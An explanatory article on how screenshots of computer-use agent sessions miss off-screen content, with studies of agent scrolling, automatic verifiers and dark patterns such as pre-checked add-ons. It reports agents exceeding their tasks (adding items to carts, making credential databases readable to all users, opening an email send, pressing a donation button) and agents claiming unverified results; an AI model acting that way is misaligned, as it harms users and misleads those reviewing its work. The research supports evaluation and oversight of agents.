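# What Screenshots of Computer-Use Agents Miss: Off-Screen Page Content, Hidden Tabs and Background Windows

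## What a screenshot of an agent session contains

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by clicking, typing and scrolling, for example to fill in forms, test websites or shop. It typically receives a screenshot, chooses an action, and receives another screenshot after the action has run. Developers often keep these screenshots, and anyone who later wants to know what the agent did will probably start with them. But each screenshot shows only one display, or the visible part of one browser tab, at one moment.

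In a hypothetical example, someone asks an agent to buy a particular pair of $60 headphones and nothing else. The session leaves five screenshots: the product page, a cart containing only the headphones, a completed address form, a payment page with the right card and a "Place order" button, and a thank-you page with an order number. All five look right, but the payment page continues below the edge of the browser window, where the shop has already ticked a box for a two-year protection plan at $8.99. Clicking "Place order" buys the plan along with the headphones. A log of the agent's clicks would not reveal this either, because the agent never touched the box.

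The viewport is the part of a web page visible in the browser window at a given moment. Content below the fold is lower than the first viewport, so a visitor sees it only after scrolling. The click on "Place order" is a submitting action, meaning a click or key press that pays, sends a form or accepts terms. It submits the form state, which is the current value of every field and checkbox in the form, including those out of view. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend. The ticked box is an example of preselection, a dark pattern in which an option that benefits the seller is already switched on.

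People who build automatic checkers for agents count a task as failed if the agent adds an extra like the protection plan. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that a user would forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not a warranty bought alongside the product.

### The capture loop

The model does not touch the computer itself. Between the two sits a harness, the program around the model that carries out its actions and returns captures or page text. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, breaks the cycle into five steps:

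1. The developer sends the model a task, with the computer tool switched on.
2. The model returns a list of actions, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the harness inspects the list.
3. The harness runs every action in order.
4. The harness captures the updated screen and sends the image back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions.

Google describes much the same loop in four steps. In its version, the first request already includes a screenshot, and the model's reply may contain a safety decision that allows the action, blocks it or requires the user to confirm it.

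With current tools, a session can contain fewer screenshots than actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for an agent that controls a whole desktop, describes a model that can return several actions in one turn. The harness runs them in sequence and stops at the first failure. Only the screenshot and zoom actions need an image in their result; for a click, the text "OK" is enough. Claude, Anthropic's model, usually ends such a batch with a screenshot, and the harness can attach one when it doesn't. Anthropic warns that a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, so a developer who wants a human to approve consequential steps has to put the check before each action. It also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after every step.

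Google's sample code takes one screenshot after all the actions in a turn and attaches that same image to each action's result. If an agent clicks three times in one turn, the record holds three copies of the screenshot taken after the third click.

The gaps between screenshots can be even wider when the model writes code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write a short script, which the harness runs in the browser or desktop. One script can contain many actions, loops and conditions, and it returns an image only where the code specifies one. OpenAI advises taking a new screenshot after each short group of actions, but a dialog that opens and closes in the middle of a script may not appear in any of them.

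### What one image covers

Anthropic's desktop tool has the widest view of the current tools. Its screenshot action captures "the full display", which is usually a virtual monitor running a small Linux desktop. The image shows what a person would see on that monitor, including the browser's toolbar and the edges of any windows that stick out behind the front one. The harness often has to shrink the image because the model accepts images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's sample code would reduce a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels to roughly 1330 by 864. The tool therefore has a separate zoom action that returns one region of the display at full resolution so that the model can read small text.

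Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a narrower capture for tasks that stay inside web pages. The screenshot shows only the viewport, without the window frame or desktop. Captures and actions use the active tab, the one in front, unless the model names a different one.

Google's sample harness controls the browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. It opens one tab, which Playwright calls a "page", with a viewport of 1440 by 900 pixels. On every turn, it takes a screenshot of that tab and sends it along with the page's URL.

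OpenAI leaves more to the developer. Under its current guide, the harness should run the permitted actions and then "capture the updated screen", and what counts as the screen depends on the harness. In a sample about picking up a parcel, it is one Playwright page with a 1024 by 768 viewport. In OpenAI's integration recipes, it can also be an entire virtual desktop. Under the older guide, the harness was supposed to capture the "full UI state", but a screenshot cannot show all of that.

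The table shows what each type of capture includes. A covered window is one behind another window. A full-page screenshot is a single image of a page's whole scrollable height. The table includes this type for comparison, although none of the vendors' captures described above is full-page.

| Type of capture | Rest of the page | Other tabs | Covered windows | Other displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
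| Full display | No | No, apart from titles in the browser's tab strip | No, apart from edges that stick out | No |
| Viewport of one tab | No | No, though a call can name another tab and photograph that one instead | No | No |
| One Playwright page | No | No | No | No |
| Zoomed region | No | No | No | No |
| Full-page screenshot | Mostly | No | No | No |

The browser stores far more of a page than it displays. The DOM is its internal tree of everything on the page, visible or not. The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's elements, with their roles and states such as "checked", which browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. In the headphones example, an accessibility tree of the whole payment page would list the protection plan as a checked checkbox. Many harnesses now pass this kind of text to the model. Anthropic's browser tool has an action for reading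 the page, but by default it returns only visible elements, and the model has to request the ones outside the viewport.

### The agent's view and the reviewer's record

The agent uses a screenshot to decide what to do next. Later, a person, or a program acting for one, may use it to check what happened. In the headphones example, neither the agent nor the reviewer saw the protection plan, but one can easily see content that the other misses.

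Page text is the clearest example of content that reaches only the agent. In one of OpenAI's samples, an agent makes a visitor badge for someone named Mira, using a harness that lets it read the page, type and click. It fills in the name, presses the button and finishes without taking a screenshot. Anthropic's browser tool also lets the model set a checkbox directly, using a reference from the accessibility tree. An agent could find a ticked box far down a page and clear it while every saved screenshot showed the top. Anthropic recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot, because the text often takes less processing and gives the model something precise to click on. Screenshots will miss much of the work done by agents that follow this advice.

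A reviewer can also have images that the agent lacks. Each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (a token is the unit of text or image data that a model processes), so a long session fills up the model's working context. Anthropic describes how a harness can drop old screenshots, for instance by keeping the last three and clearing the rest every 25 turns. It advises against this on its newest models, where removing an image also invalidates the reasoning that the model produced after it. Where a harness does drop images, an agent at step 60 may no longer have the screenshot of the terms it passed at step 10, although a saved copy is still on the developer's disk. The saved copy may also be sharper if the harness stored the original and sent the model a reduced version.

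The developer decides whether to save a copy. Anthropic notes that screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard inputs stay in the developer's environment and that Anthropic does not store them there. The tool description in one OpenAI sample includes an instruction to keep screenshots in memory, so no image file remains unless other code saves one. An OpenAI example notebook that uses hosted desktops from the company Daytona ends by playing back a recording of the session. For OpenAI's hosted agents, *Observability and usage* describes logs where developers can review an agent's turns and tool calls. A reviewer may therefore have a video, still images, a list of actions, some mixture of these, or very little.

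An automatic checker's accuracy depends on which parts of the session it reads. Rosset and colleagues compared three checkers that judge whether a web agent completed its task. The one from WebVoyager, an earlier web-agent project, reads the screenshots (by default the last 30, if there are more) and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and at most five selected screenshots, but not the final answer. Their own Universal Verifier reads the screenshots, actions and final answer, and picks the most relevant images for each requirement of the task. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, the Universal Verifier passed 1% of the failed runs as successes, against 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager's checker. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, the figures were 8%, 40% and 60%. A stronger underlying model closed part of the gap but also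 rejected many more successful runs.

The Universal Verifier checks separately for things the user did not ask for. In one run, the task was to compare shipping costs for a car part, and this check caught that the agent had also added the part to the cart. It could catch this because the agent had clicked something and a screenshot showed the result. If a shop has already ticked a box below the visible part of the page, there is no click and no screenshot of the box, so this kind of check would miss it.

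A reviewer working from screenshots can also reject a correct claim. When an agent's claim conflicts with the screenshots, the Universal Verifier relies on the screenshots, which is sensible when an agent may invent things. One annotator in the study had credited an agent for listing the services at some UPS locations, then checked the images again and found none of those services in them. If an agent had read such details correctly from page text outside the viewport, a reviewer with only the images would have had the same reason to mark it down.

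One remedy is to look beyond the recording. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of evidence: the saved session, the current interface, and stored state such as files and database records. For the headphones, these would be the five images and the clicks, a fresh look at the customer's order page, and the shop's own record of the order, which the customer's software normally cannot reach. The paper treats an agent's announcement that it has finished as a claim that still needs evidence.

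On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, a judge that saw only the observations it was given wrongly passed 27.9% of failed runs. The VeriCUA checker, which could inspect the machine afterwards, wrongly passed 13.9%. Some of that improvement comes from the scoring, because VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of the runs and these were counted as verdicts of failure, which can't wrongly pass a run. VeriCUA also recognised slightly fewer of the successful runs, 71.3% against 75.0%.

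*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of harm that a later inspection found. In a task about file permissions, the screenshots did not show which files the agent had affected. The paper's checker searched the machine and found that hidden credential databases, well outside the task, had become readable to every user. In another run, the user had asked the agent only to add recipients to an email, but the checker opened the live screen and found a "Sending" dialog.

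In their measurements, screenshots did better than these examples suggest. The score was F1, which combines how many unsafe runs a checker catches with how often its alarms are right, on a scale to 100. A checker that saw only the last screenshot scored 11.1, and one that saw all of them scored 69.1. SCOUT, which listed the risks for each task and then inspected the machine, scored 75.4. Two checkers with access to the machine but no such list scored 38.9 and 29.4, well below the one that saw every screenshot. The comparison is slightly inexact because the checkers that inspected a live machine each judged fresh runs, while the screenshot-only ones shared a set. SCOUT also uses the saved screenshots to check things the machine no longer shows, such as a form that disappeared when the browser moved to the next page.

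## Page content outside the viewport, and whether agents scroll to it

Simple arithmetic gives the share of a page that a set of screenshots shows. Let H be the height of the whole page, h the height of the viewport, and s₁, s₂ and so on the scroll positions at which the harness took a screenshot, all in pixels. A screenshot at position s shows the strip of the page from s to s + h. The share of the page that appears in at least one screenshot is the combined length of these strips, counting any overlap once, divided by H:

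coverage = length of ([s₁, s₁ + h] ∪ [s₂, s₂ + h] ∪ …) ÷ H

Suppose the payment page in the headphones example is 4,500 pixels tall and the viewport is 900. The agent looks at the top, scrolls down one screen and then presses the End key to jump to the bottom. The screenshots come from scroll positions 0, 900 and 3,600, and together show 2,700 pixels, or 60% of the page. Everything between 1,800 and 3,600 is missing, including a checkbox at 2,400. A reviewer would see the top of the page and the "Place order" button at the bottom, and might not notice the gap unless the harness had also saved the scroll positions.

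Five screenshots, 900 pixels apart, would have covered the whole page, but some pages can need more. If a 100-pixel banner sticks to the bottom of the window, each screenshot shows only 800 pixels of the page, and screenshots at scroll positions 0 and 900 miss the rows from 800 to 900. Some pages also grow as the visitor scrolls, so H isn't fixed. The formula also doesn't account for changes over time, such as a box that is empty in a screenshot at step 3 but ticked by step 9.

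### How agents skip the middle of a page

Agents can skip content by ordinary scrolling as well as by pressing the End key. The scroll action in Anthropic's browser tool moves the page by 1 to 10 notches of a mouse wheel. If each notch moves the page 100 pixels, a ten-notch scroll moves it 1,000 pixels, which skips a 100-pixel strip in a 900-pixel viewport.

The same tool has other actions that target an element directly. "Find" takes a description such as "add to cart button" and returns references to matching elements, and "scroll to" brings a referenced element into view. The model can also click on a reference without scrolling first. Anthropic advises using references wherever the page has a usable accessibility tree because they still work when the layout shifts. On the 4,500-pixel payment page, an agent could take one screenshot at the top, get a reference to "Place order" and click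 it. The browser software would bring the button into view and press it in a single step, and the next screenshot would show the thank-you page. The agent's screenshots would have covered 20% of the payment page.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that records visitors' scrolling, typing and mouse movements, and sent seven browsing agents to it for 1,000 runs each. The tasks were booking a flight, shopping, and posting in a forum. All seven agents scrolled in jumps, without the smooth motion of a person. Skyvern, an open-source agent, and Meta's Manus most clearly jumped straight to particular elements, repeatedly landing at the same positions. Skyvern probably does this because it uses Playwright, which by default scrolls an element into view before acting on it. OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet scrolled in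 a series of shorter bursts, which looks more like reading down the page. Browser Use, another open-source agent, did both.

To tell agents apart from people, Wang and colleagues measured the distance and duration of each scroll, but not how much of the page reached a screenshot. Every agent completed all three tasks, including the ones that jumped past the middle of a page. An agent can skip that content and still succeed if the task doesn't depend on it.

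### Scrolling regions inside the page

Even 100% coverage of a page leaves out content hidden inside any part that scrolls separately. A shop might put its terms in a box 200 pixels tall that holds 2,000 pixels of text. Screenshots taken all the way down the page would show only the first tenth of the terms, and so would a full-page image. Each of these regions has its own H and h, and the formula applies to each one separately. For a carousel, a row of items that slides sideways, H and h are widths instead of heights.

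An agent has to aim at a region to scroll it. Anthropic's scroll action takes a viewport position and a direction, and the browser scrolls the region at that position. An agent that always scrolls at the centre of the window may never scroll an order summary at the side.

Scrollable regions are common, and models are bad at spotting them. For *Chart the Invisible*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 667 screenshots of phone apps with something to scroll, and 303 of them contained more than one scrollable region. When asked to mark all the regions on 67 of these screens, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, found 29% of the regions. Often no scrollbar or arrow shows that a region scrolls.

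### What the browser submits

When someone submits a form, the browser includes a ticked checkbox whether or not anyone has seen it. Under the HTML standard, which browsers follow, the browser goes through the form's controls in DOM order. It skips disabled controls, controls without a name, buttons other than the one pressed, and unselected checkboxes and radio buttons. It adds the rest as name-value pairs. The browser sends a ticked box with no value of its own as "on", so the order for the headphones might include "protection_plan=on" alongside the delivery address.

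When a browser submits a form, it includes a ticked box regardless of scroll position, even if the page's styling hides the box completely. A control can also belong to a form while sitting in a different part of the page. Many shops collect the values with their own scripts, which could in principle check whether the box had ever come into view. But a script that only reads the box will find it ticked whether or not it was ever in view.

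If a required box in a form is empty, the browser refuses to submit the form and usually scrolls to the box. An agent that missed an empty "I accept the terms" box near the middle of the page would probably end up seeing it, and so would the reviewer. A box that the shop has already ticked causes no error, so the browser doesn't scroll to it.

### Finding a target that is off-screen

A box like this therefore appears in a screenshot only if the agent scrolls to it. Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of scrolling, using phone apps. They collected 218 single interactions from 55 Android apps, 36 of them in Chinese and 19 in English. In 192 cases the agent had to swipe to reach the target, and in the other 26 the target was already visible and needed only a click. They tested two general models (GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL) and five models specialised in operating interfaces. Each model received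 the current screenshot and a description of the element to find, and the researchers checked only its next action. A swipe counted as correct if it was in the right place and direction, whatever its length.

| Type of case | Correct next action, average of seven agents |
|---|---|
| Click on a visible target | 90.1% |
| All swipes | 42.9% |
| Vertical swipes | 57.4% |
| Horizontal swipes | 25.3% |
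| Swipes of a region filling most of the screen | 44.6% |
| Swipes of a smaller region | 41.3% |
| Target partly visible | 36.8% |
| Target hidden or nearly so | 47.2% |

Three of the specialised models got every click right but at most 42.2% of the swipes. Direction mattered most, and region size had very little effect. Partly visible targets were harder than hidden ones, perhaps because an agent can tap the part that shows.

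When the agents failed on a swipe, 83.73% of the failures were clicks on a wrong but visible target. These clicks made up 47.8% of all the cases that called for a swipe. Hu and colleagues call this greedy interaction, meaning that the agent picks whichever element on the screen seems most likely to advance the task, even if the right one is off-screen.

Their remedy is Hagasu, a separate model that predicts where the scrollable regions are in the agent's screenshot at each step. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 540 of their screenshots, with the regions labelled by hand. The harness draws numbered boxes around the predicted regions and adds a sentence to the agent's prompt explaining the boxes. The agent still chooses its own action.

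Hagasu found 78.5% of the scrollable regions in the test screenshots, but about a third of its boxes were wrong, and it got the complete set right on only 43% of screens. In an offline test on recorded tasks, nine models chose to swipe in 46.0% of the steps that needed it when they had no boxes, and in 53.9% when they had Hagasu's. Boxes drawn by people did no better, at 52.6%. So most of the missed swipes in this test had a cause other than the models not knowing where they could scroll.

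The gain was larger when agents carried out whole tasks on a real phone. Three agents attempted 18 tasks three times each, and success rose from 64.8% (105 of 162 runs) without Hagasu to 82.7% (134 of 162) with it. The paper's abstract attributes this result to nine agents, but nine is the number in the offline test. Each run took about 49 seconds longer with Hagasu. Every task required a swipe, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes get in the way when no swipe is needed. The offline test suggests they do slightly, with correct clicks falling from 95.2% to 93.5%.

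The boxes can also mislead agents. In one run, an agent had to find a Korean rail pass in the travel app TrainPal. The pass was in a full catalogue behind a "View more" link, which was hidden under the navigation bar at the bottom of the screen. Hagasu marked a carousel on the page but not the page itself. The agent swiped to the end of the carousel, kept swiping, and gave up. Without Hagasu, the same agent had scrolled the page and found the pass.

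The tendency to act on what is visible may well carry over to a web checkout, because the models and the loop of screenshots and actions are much the same. The percentages probably won't. Phone screens are small, and apps are full of carousels that need sideways swipes, which the agents handled worst, while a checkout page mostly scrolls down. A web harness may also give the agent page text, which the agents in this study didn't have.

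The checkout is also harder than the tasks in Hu and colleagues' phone study, which gave every agent a description of the element it had to find. Someone buying headphones doesn't mention a protection plan, so the agent doesn't know to look for one. If "Place order" is on the screen, clicking it is the correct next step for the task as the user stated it. The study measures how well agents search for something they know about, but a buyer's agent also needs to check for things nobody has mentioned.

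Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, ran a similar test on web pages. They built working replicas of 16 applications, including a shop modelled on Walmart's, and set 601 tasks in which the agent had to bring a target into view and click it within eight actions. The viewport was 1440 by 900 pixels, and the agents saw only screenshots. On the tasks that needed scrolling, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 86.2% of the time, and three small open models succeeded 10.8% to 15.0% of the time. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, but they were tested on only three of the scrolling tasks.

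The open models mostly failed by not scrolling. Qwen3-VL left out the scroll in 207 of the 247 failed runs where the solution included one. A fixed scrolling routine, given no information about the target, brought it into view in 68.8% of the scrolling tasks, though this was easier than the models' task because the routine didn't have to click on anything.

These scores probably overstate how well the agents would do at checkouts, because the prompt warned them that the target might not be visible and listed scrolling among the ways to reveal it. It also told them to aim each scroll at the right region, such as a sidebar or the main feed. Still, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the small models suggests that a strong model given that warning can find a known target on a web page most of the time.

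### Reminding the agent that there is more page

Some harnesses warn the model at every step if an action's target is outside the viewport. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) uses 355 tasks on GitLab, Magento and WordPress to test agents that reuse procedures they learned on an earlier version of a website. The paper also introduces a method for choosing the next action when a page has changed. The model proposes two candidate actions, and the harness checks whether each one's target exists on the live page, is visible and enabled, is covered by something else, and lies inside the viewport. A second call to the model then compares the candidates using the results of these checks.

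The harness notes whether the page can still scroll to content outside the current viewport, so that the model doesn't treat "not visible" as "absent". If the page can scroll further, a candidate action whose target is missing may only need a scroll first, so the harness lowers its score but doesn't discard it. If there is little left to scroll, a missing target counts more heavily against the action. The paper says that on long pages, product tables and administrative dashboards, the control an agent needs is often below the visible area.

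The paper doesn't measure the effect of the reachability notes alone. On the Magento tasks, letting the model compare two candidates without any notes raised success from 32.73% to 37.04%. Adding the notes from all the checks, including reachability, raised it another 2.14 points to 39.18%. The notes also cover only the targets of actions the agent is already considering. An agent about to click a visible, enabled "Place order" button would get no warning about the ticked box a few screens up the page. Before any submitting action, a harness could use the same information to report how much of the page the agent has not yet seen.

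### How far agents scroll when nobody asks them to

There are fewer measurements of unprompted scrolling, and the clearest ones come from older models. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian newspaper's site and put a combined digital and print subscription offer exactly one viewport below the fold. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash visited the site through the Browser Use framework. None of them retrieved the offer, and they instead chose the first subscription that partly fitted. When told to browse for discount codes, Claude found the offer in 8 runs out of 10, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none.

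The researchers then put a coupon on the tenth page of a feed that loads more as the visitor scrolls, and asked the agents for that coupon specifically. No agent reached it. Gemini scrolled an average of 0.7 times per run, GPT-4o 0.8 and Claude 2.5, and no run had more than five scrolls. Those models are well over a year old, and the agents worked mainly from page structure. The result is still a useful warning, because a single extra screen was enough to make agents miss the offer until the instructions changed.

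*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on how an item's place on the page affects whether agents click it. The experiment used saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. Four agents could scroll up and down in steps of 600 pixels through a viewport 1,200 pixels tall, so consecutive screenshots overlapped by half. The researchers did not tell the agents which item to choose, and recorded how often they clicked one particular item. Most clicks went to the first few items on the page. Moving the tracked item from the top to the middle or the bottom lowered its share of clicks for nearly every agent and site. With UI-TARS, an open model, the item drew 25.6% of clicks in its original place and 11.1% in last place. UI-TARS mentioned the item in its reasoning in 55.6% of runs when it was at the top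 and 28.6% when it was last.

The drop in mentions is consistent with an agent that often stopped before the end of the page, but it doesn't prove that. An agent can also see an item and pass over it. When the researchers moved the item to a sidebar, OpenAI's agent named it in 45% of runs but clicked it in only 5.5%.

Agents tend to favour the first option even in experiments that weren't about scrolling. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, agents chose the option presented first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and the preference became almost automatic when they worked from images. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured products in the top row. Most of that advantage remained when the agents were told to ignore position, and it fell by roughly half when they were also told to prioritise price. An agent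 that settles early on something near the top has little reason to scroll, so its screenshots will mostly show the first screen or two of the page.

More scrolling isn't always better. In a failure analysis of *BrowserForge* (2026), a system for running many browser sessions in parallel, 20% of runs ended in five or more scrolls in a row. Agents switched between scrolling and returning to earlier pages without settling on a goal. Such a run might score well on coverage and still fail.

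A larger viewport also raises coverage, without the agent having to decide to scroll. If the payment page stayed 4,500 pixels tall, the first screenshot would show 17% of it at a viewport height of 768 pixels, 24% at 1,080 pixels, and 48% at 2,160 pixels, the height of a 4K screen. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software, includes tests at these three screen sizes. Agents could explore less on larger screens because more of the interface was visible at once, but they made more mistakes about where things were on the screen and did worse overall.

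Kim and colleagues also tested five viewport sizes, from phone to desktop. An untrained Qwen3-VL scored between 39.4% and 48.0%, with no clear advantage for larger viewports. Because they kept only tasks whose target started out hidden at every size, the comparison can't show how often a larger viewport would have made scrolling unnecessary.

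## Pre-checked add-ons and hidden conditions: experiments with people and agents

People also miss extras like the protection plan, and researchers studied how page design steers people before they studied agents. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested cookie banners with and without an opt-out button on the first page. Removing the button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, according to *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). *SusBench* also cites Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), who found that hidden information, trick questions and similar designs made people much more likely to sign up for services they didn't want. Less educated participants were more susceptible.

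The banner experiment shows that a small obstacle changes what people do, but it did not measure the effect of scrolling. Also, a visitor who dislikes cookies knows there is something to refuse and can look for the button, whereas the shopper in the headphones example has no reason to look for a protection plan.

### People and agents on the same shopping sites

Guo and colleagues tested people and agents on the same dark patterns. They wrote a browser extension that adds a pattern to a real web page as it loads and records what the visitor does. They made 123 insertions on 55 live sites, including Amazon, Costco and Booking, and wrote 313 tasks in which the visitor encounters them, such as adding a particular jacket to the bag.

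Twenty-nine people, with a median age of 25, each did 10 to 20 of the tasks on a laptop. The researchers told them it was a simulated shopping experiment and said nothing about dark patterns. Afterwards, 25 of them said they thought the patterns had come from the websites themselves.

The researchers also tested five agents in a browser window of 1470 by 750 pixels. Three ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 through Browser Use, which gives the model both a screenshot and a list of page elements. The other two, Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 4 and an OpenAI agent based on GPT-4o, received only screenshots.

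A typical inserted preselection pattern offered "Add Refresh+ for $99.99/yr", already selected, next to "No, thanks". Visitors avoided the pattern only if they switched to "No, thanks". (One sentence in the paper reverses the definition of avoidance, but the paper's examples make the scoring clear.) The table shows how often people and agents avoided each of five patterns, and the average over all nine patterns in the study.

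| Pattern | People | Browser Use, three models | Screenshots only, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection | 44.1% | 13.3% to 36.7% | 18.8% and 24.1% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3% to 8.6% | 9.4% and 14.7% |
| Trick wording | 46.7% | 42.9% to 52.3% | 34.1% and 44.1% |
| Pop-up ad | 86.2% | 93.1% to 100% | 65.5% for both |
| Disguised ad | 60.0% | 45.2% to 69.0% | 83.9% for both |
| All nine patterns | 67.5% | 63.8% to 68.3% | 62.4% and 63.7% |

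All five agents did worse than people on preselection, but the gap is uncertain. Judging by the error margins, each agent made only about 30 attempts. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between people and an agent, or between two agents, was statistically significant for any single pattern. The differences between patterns are much better established. Preselection, trick wording and hidden information were the three hardest for both people and agents.

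A comparison with "false hierarchy", another of the nine patterns, suggests that preselection is hard to avoid because visitors don't have to make a choice. In false hierarchy, a page makes the seller's preferred option look like the main button and plays down the alternative. The researchers' template for it offers a protection plan with two buttons, and the visitor has to press one before adding the product to the cart. People and agents together avoided this pattern 99% of the time, so agents almost always turn down an add-on when they have to choose. The preselection template also offers a protection plan, but the plan is already selected, and agents usually keep it.

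The templates also differ in position, with the false-hierarchy plan above the "Add to cart" button and the preselected plan below it. On a tall product page in a 750-pixel window, the preselected plan could have been off-screen when the agent clicked. Guo and colleagues saved a screenshot at every step, so someone could check how often this happened, but they don't report it.

In this study, "hidden information" means information that appears only after a click. A typical page showed an extra fee only when the visitor clicked a line such as "See extra fee of the product". Anyone who never clicked counted as failing, even if they would have accepted the fee. Neither scrolling nor a full-page screenshot would have revealed the fee, because it was not displayed until the click.

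Agents that read page elements did much better on pop-ups than screenshot-only agents. On the UPS site, the researchers added a pop-up with a hard-to-see close button. Browser Use gave the model a screenshot with a box drawn around that button, while the screenshot-only agents had to find it unaided. But the boxes hurt on disguised ads. On the Starbucks site, a fake button had the word "Advertisement" above it in small text. Browser Use drew its box around the button and left out the label, so the model may have mistaken the ad for the real checkout button. Page structure contains more information than a screenshot, but the model gets only the parts that the harness passes on.

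The score for OpenAI's agent may understate how well it would do with a real user. The agent often stopped to ask for confirmation, and since no user was present, the researchers had a second model answer. That model replied "yes" to requests for permission, but a real user might sometimes have refused.

### Extras that the shop adds without asking

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) used *DECEPTICON*, a set of 700 tasks, to test whether the dark pattern itself causes these failures or the agents just struggle with web pages. They generated 600 of the tasks on artificial shops, booking sites and information pages, and made two versions of each, one with a dark pattern and one without. The other 100 use archived copies of real pages.

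Without the pattern, agents completed 98.7% to 100% of the generated tasks and never ended up with the unwanted outcome. With it, six agents fell for the pattern in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for 200 people recruited online. On archived real pages, agents fell for it in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts and people in 33.4%. The paper's summary gives the agents' rate as over 70%, but only four of the six agents exceeded 70% on the generated tasks, and only one did on the archived pages.

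The headphones example falls under what Cuvin and colleagues call sneaking, a category that covers pre-selected add-ons, items added to the cart without the user asking, and fees shown only at checkout. In one example, a user asks for a bouquet of flowers and the shop adds a vase. Sneaking accounted for 45 of the 100 tasks on archived real pages, more than any other category.

People did worst on sneaking, where a page adds an item without saying so, and fell for it 54.5% of the time. Agents fell for it between 50.0% (o3 with Browser Use) and 86.2% (Claude Sonnet 4 with a framework called Magnitude) of the time, so the best agent did slightly better than people. On "social proof", where a page claims that many others are buying something, people fell for the pattern 17.7% of the time and agents 60.0% to 94.1%. People seem to have learned to ignore that kind of sales talk, but they have no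 such advantage with sneaking.

Four of the six agents had a prompt instruction not to interact with "useless web elements" such as logins, sign-ins and donations, which may have made things worse. Cuvin and colleagues describe one failure in which an agent left an unrequested donation in the cart. An agent that took the instruction literally would have had a reason not to remove it.

### How a log showed that an agent had bought a warranty

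A log of clicks would miss the protection plan in the headphones example, but Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to detect a very similar purchase. For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, they built TrickyArena, which has a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they can switch on and off. One pattern silently adds a warranty whenever the customer adds a product to the cart.

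The recorder, LiteAgent, attaches small scripts to the browser that log every click, scroll and key press, along with the element it affected, the page address and the time since the last action. It also records a video of the session. When a run ends, a program checks the log against a set of conditions. The program counts the warranty as bought if it went into the cart, nobody removed it, and the agent clicked the checkout button.

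This works because the researchers built the shop. They knew that a warranty was in the cart, so they could infer from the lack of a removal click that it was still there at checkout. Someone reviewing the same clicks from an ordinary shop would not know there was anything to remove. The researchers used the videos only to check the program's verdicts by hand. A video alone might not show the purchase if the warranty was in a part of the cart that the agent never scrolled to.

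Ersoy and colleagues ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, through 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. On average, the agents fell for the pattern in 41.1% of runs. The rates ranged from 12.1% for Agent-E and 14.9% for WebArena's agent to 69.3% for Browser Use and 72.3% for Skyvern. In the sneaking category, which includes the warranty, Skyvern fell for the pattern in 74.1% of runs and VisualWebArena's agent in none.

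The low scores are less impressive than they seem, because an agent that gets stuck before the checkout can't buy a warranty. WebArena's and VisualWebArena's agents completed only 30.8% of tasks even with no dark patterns present. The researchers watched 50 randomly chosen runs in which a weak agent had failed its task and escaped the dark pattern. In most, the agent had stalled at an obstacle or given up before reaching the pattern, and in only a minority had it deliberately avoided the pattern.

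We can allow for this by looking only at runs in which the agent completed its task. According to the paper's figures, Browser Use also fell for the pattern in 77% of those runs, Skyvern in 72%, Agent-E in 28% and WebArena's agent in 22%. The gap between strong and weak agents narrows but doesn't disappear, so getting stuck explains only part of it.

The logs also recorded an action that would have been hard to understand from a screenshot. In one run, Browser Use had to fetch the first sentence of a news article while several pop-ups lay over the page. It worked from page code without images, so it could press things behind the pop-ups without closing them, and it pressed the "donate now" button on a political advertisement. The same agent had ignored the advertisement when it was the only dark pattern on the site.

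### Never displayed, unnoticed or accepted

All of these scores count outcomes, and the same outcome can have different causes. The agent may never have been shown the box, either in a screenshot or in page text. It may have been shown the box without noticing it, or it may have noticed the box and accepted it.

If the only way to avoid the extra is to find the box and clear it, the chance of avoiding it is a product of three numbers:

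avoidance = d × n × r

Here d is the chance that the box reaches the agent before the submitting action, n is the chance that the agent notices a box that reaches it, and r is the chance that it clears a box it has noticed. Suppose two agents each avoid the protection plan 25% of the time. Agent A always has the box in view, notices it half the time, and clears it in half of those cases (1 × 0.5 × 0.5). Agent B has the box in view only a quarter of the time but always notices and clears it (0.25 × 1 × 1). Showing both agents the whole page would raise B's score to 100% and leave A's at 25%. Reporting only the original 25% would hide this difference.

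(The formula leaves out agents that escape by accident, like the ones that stalled before TrickyArena's checkout.)

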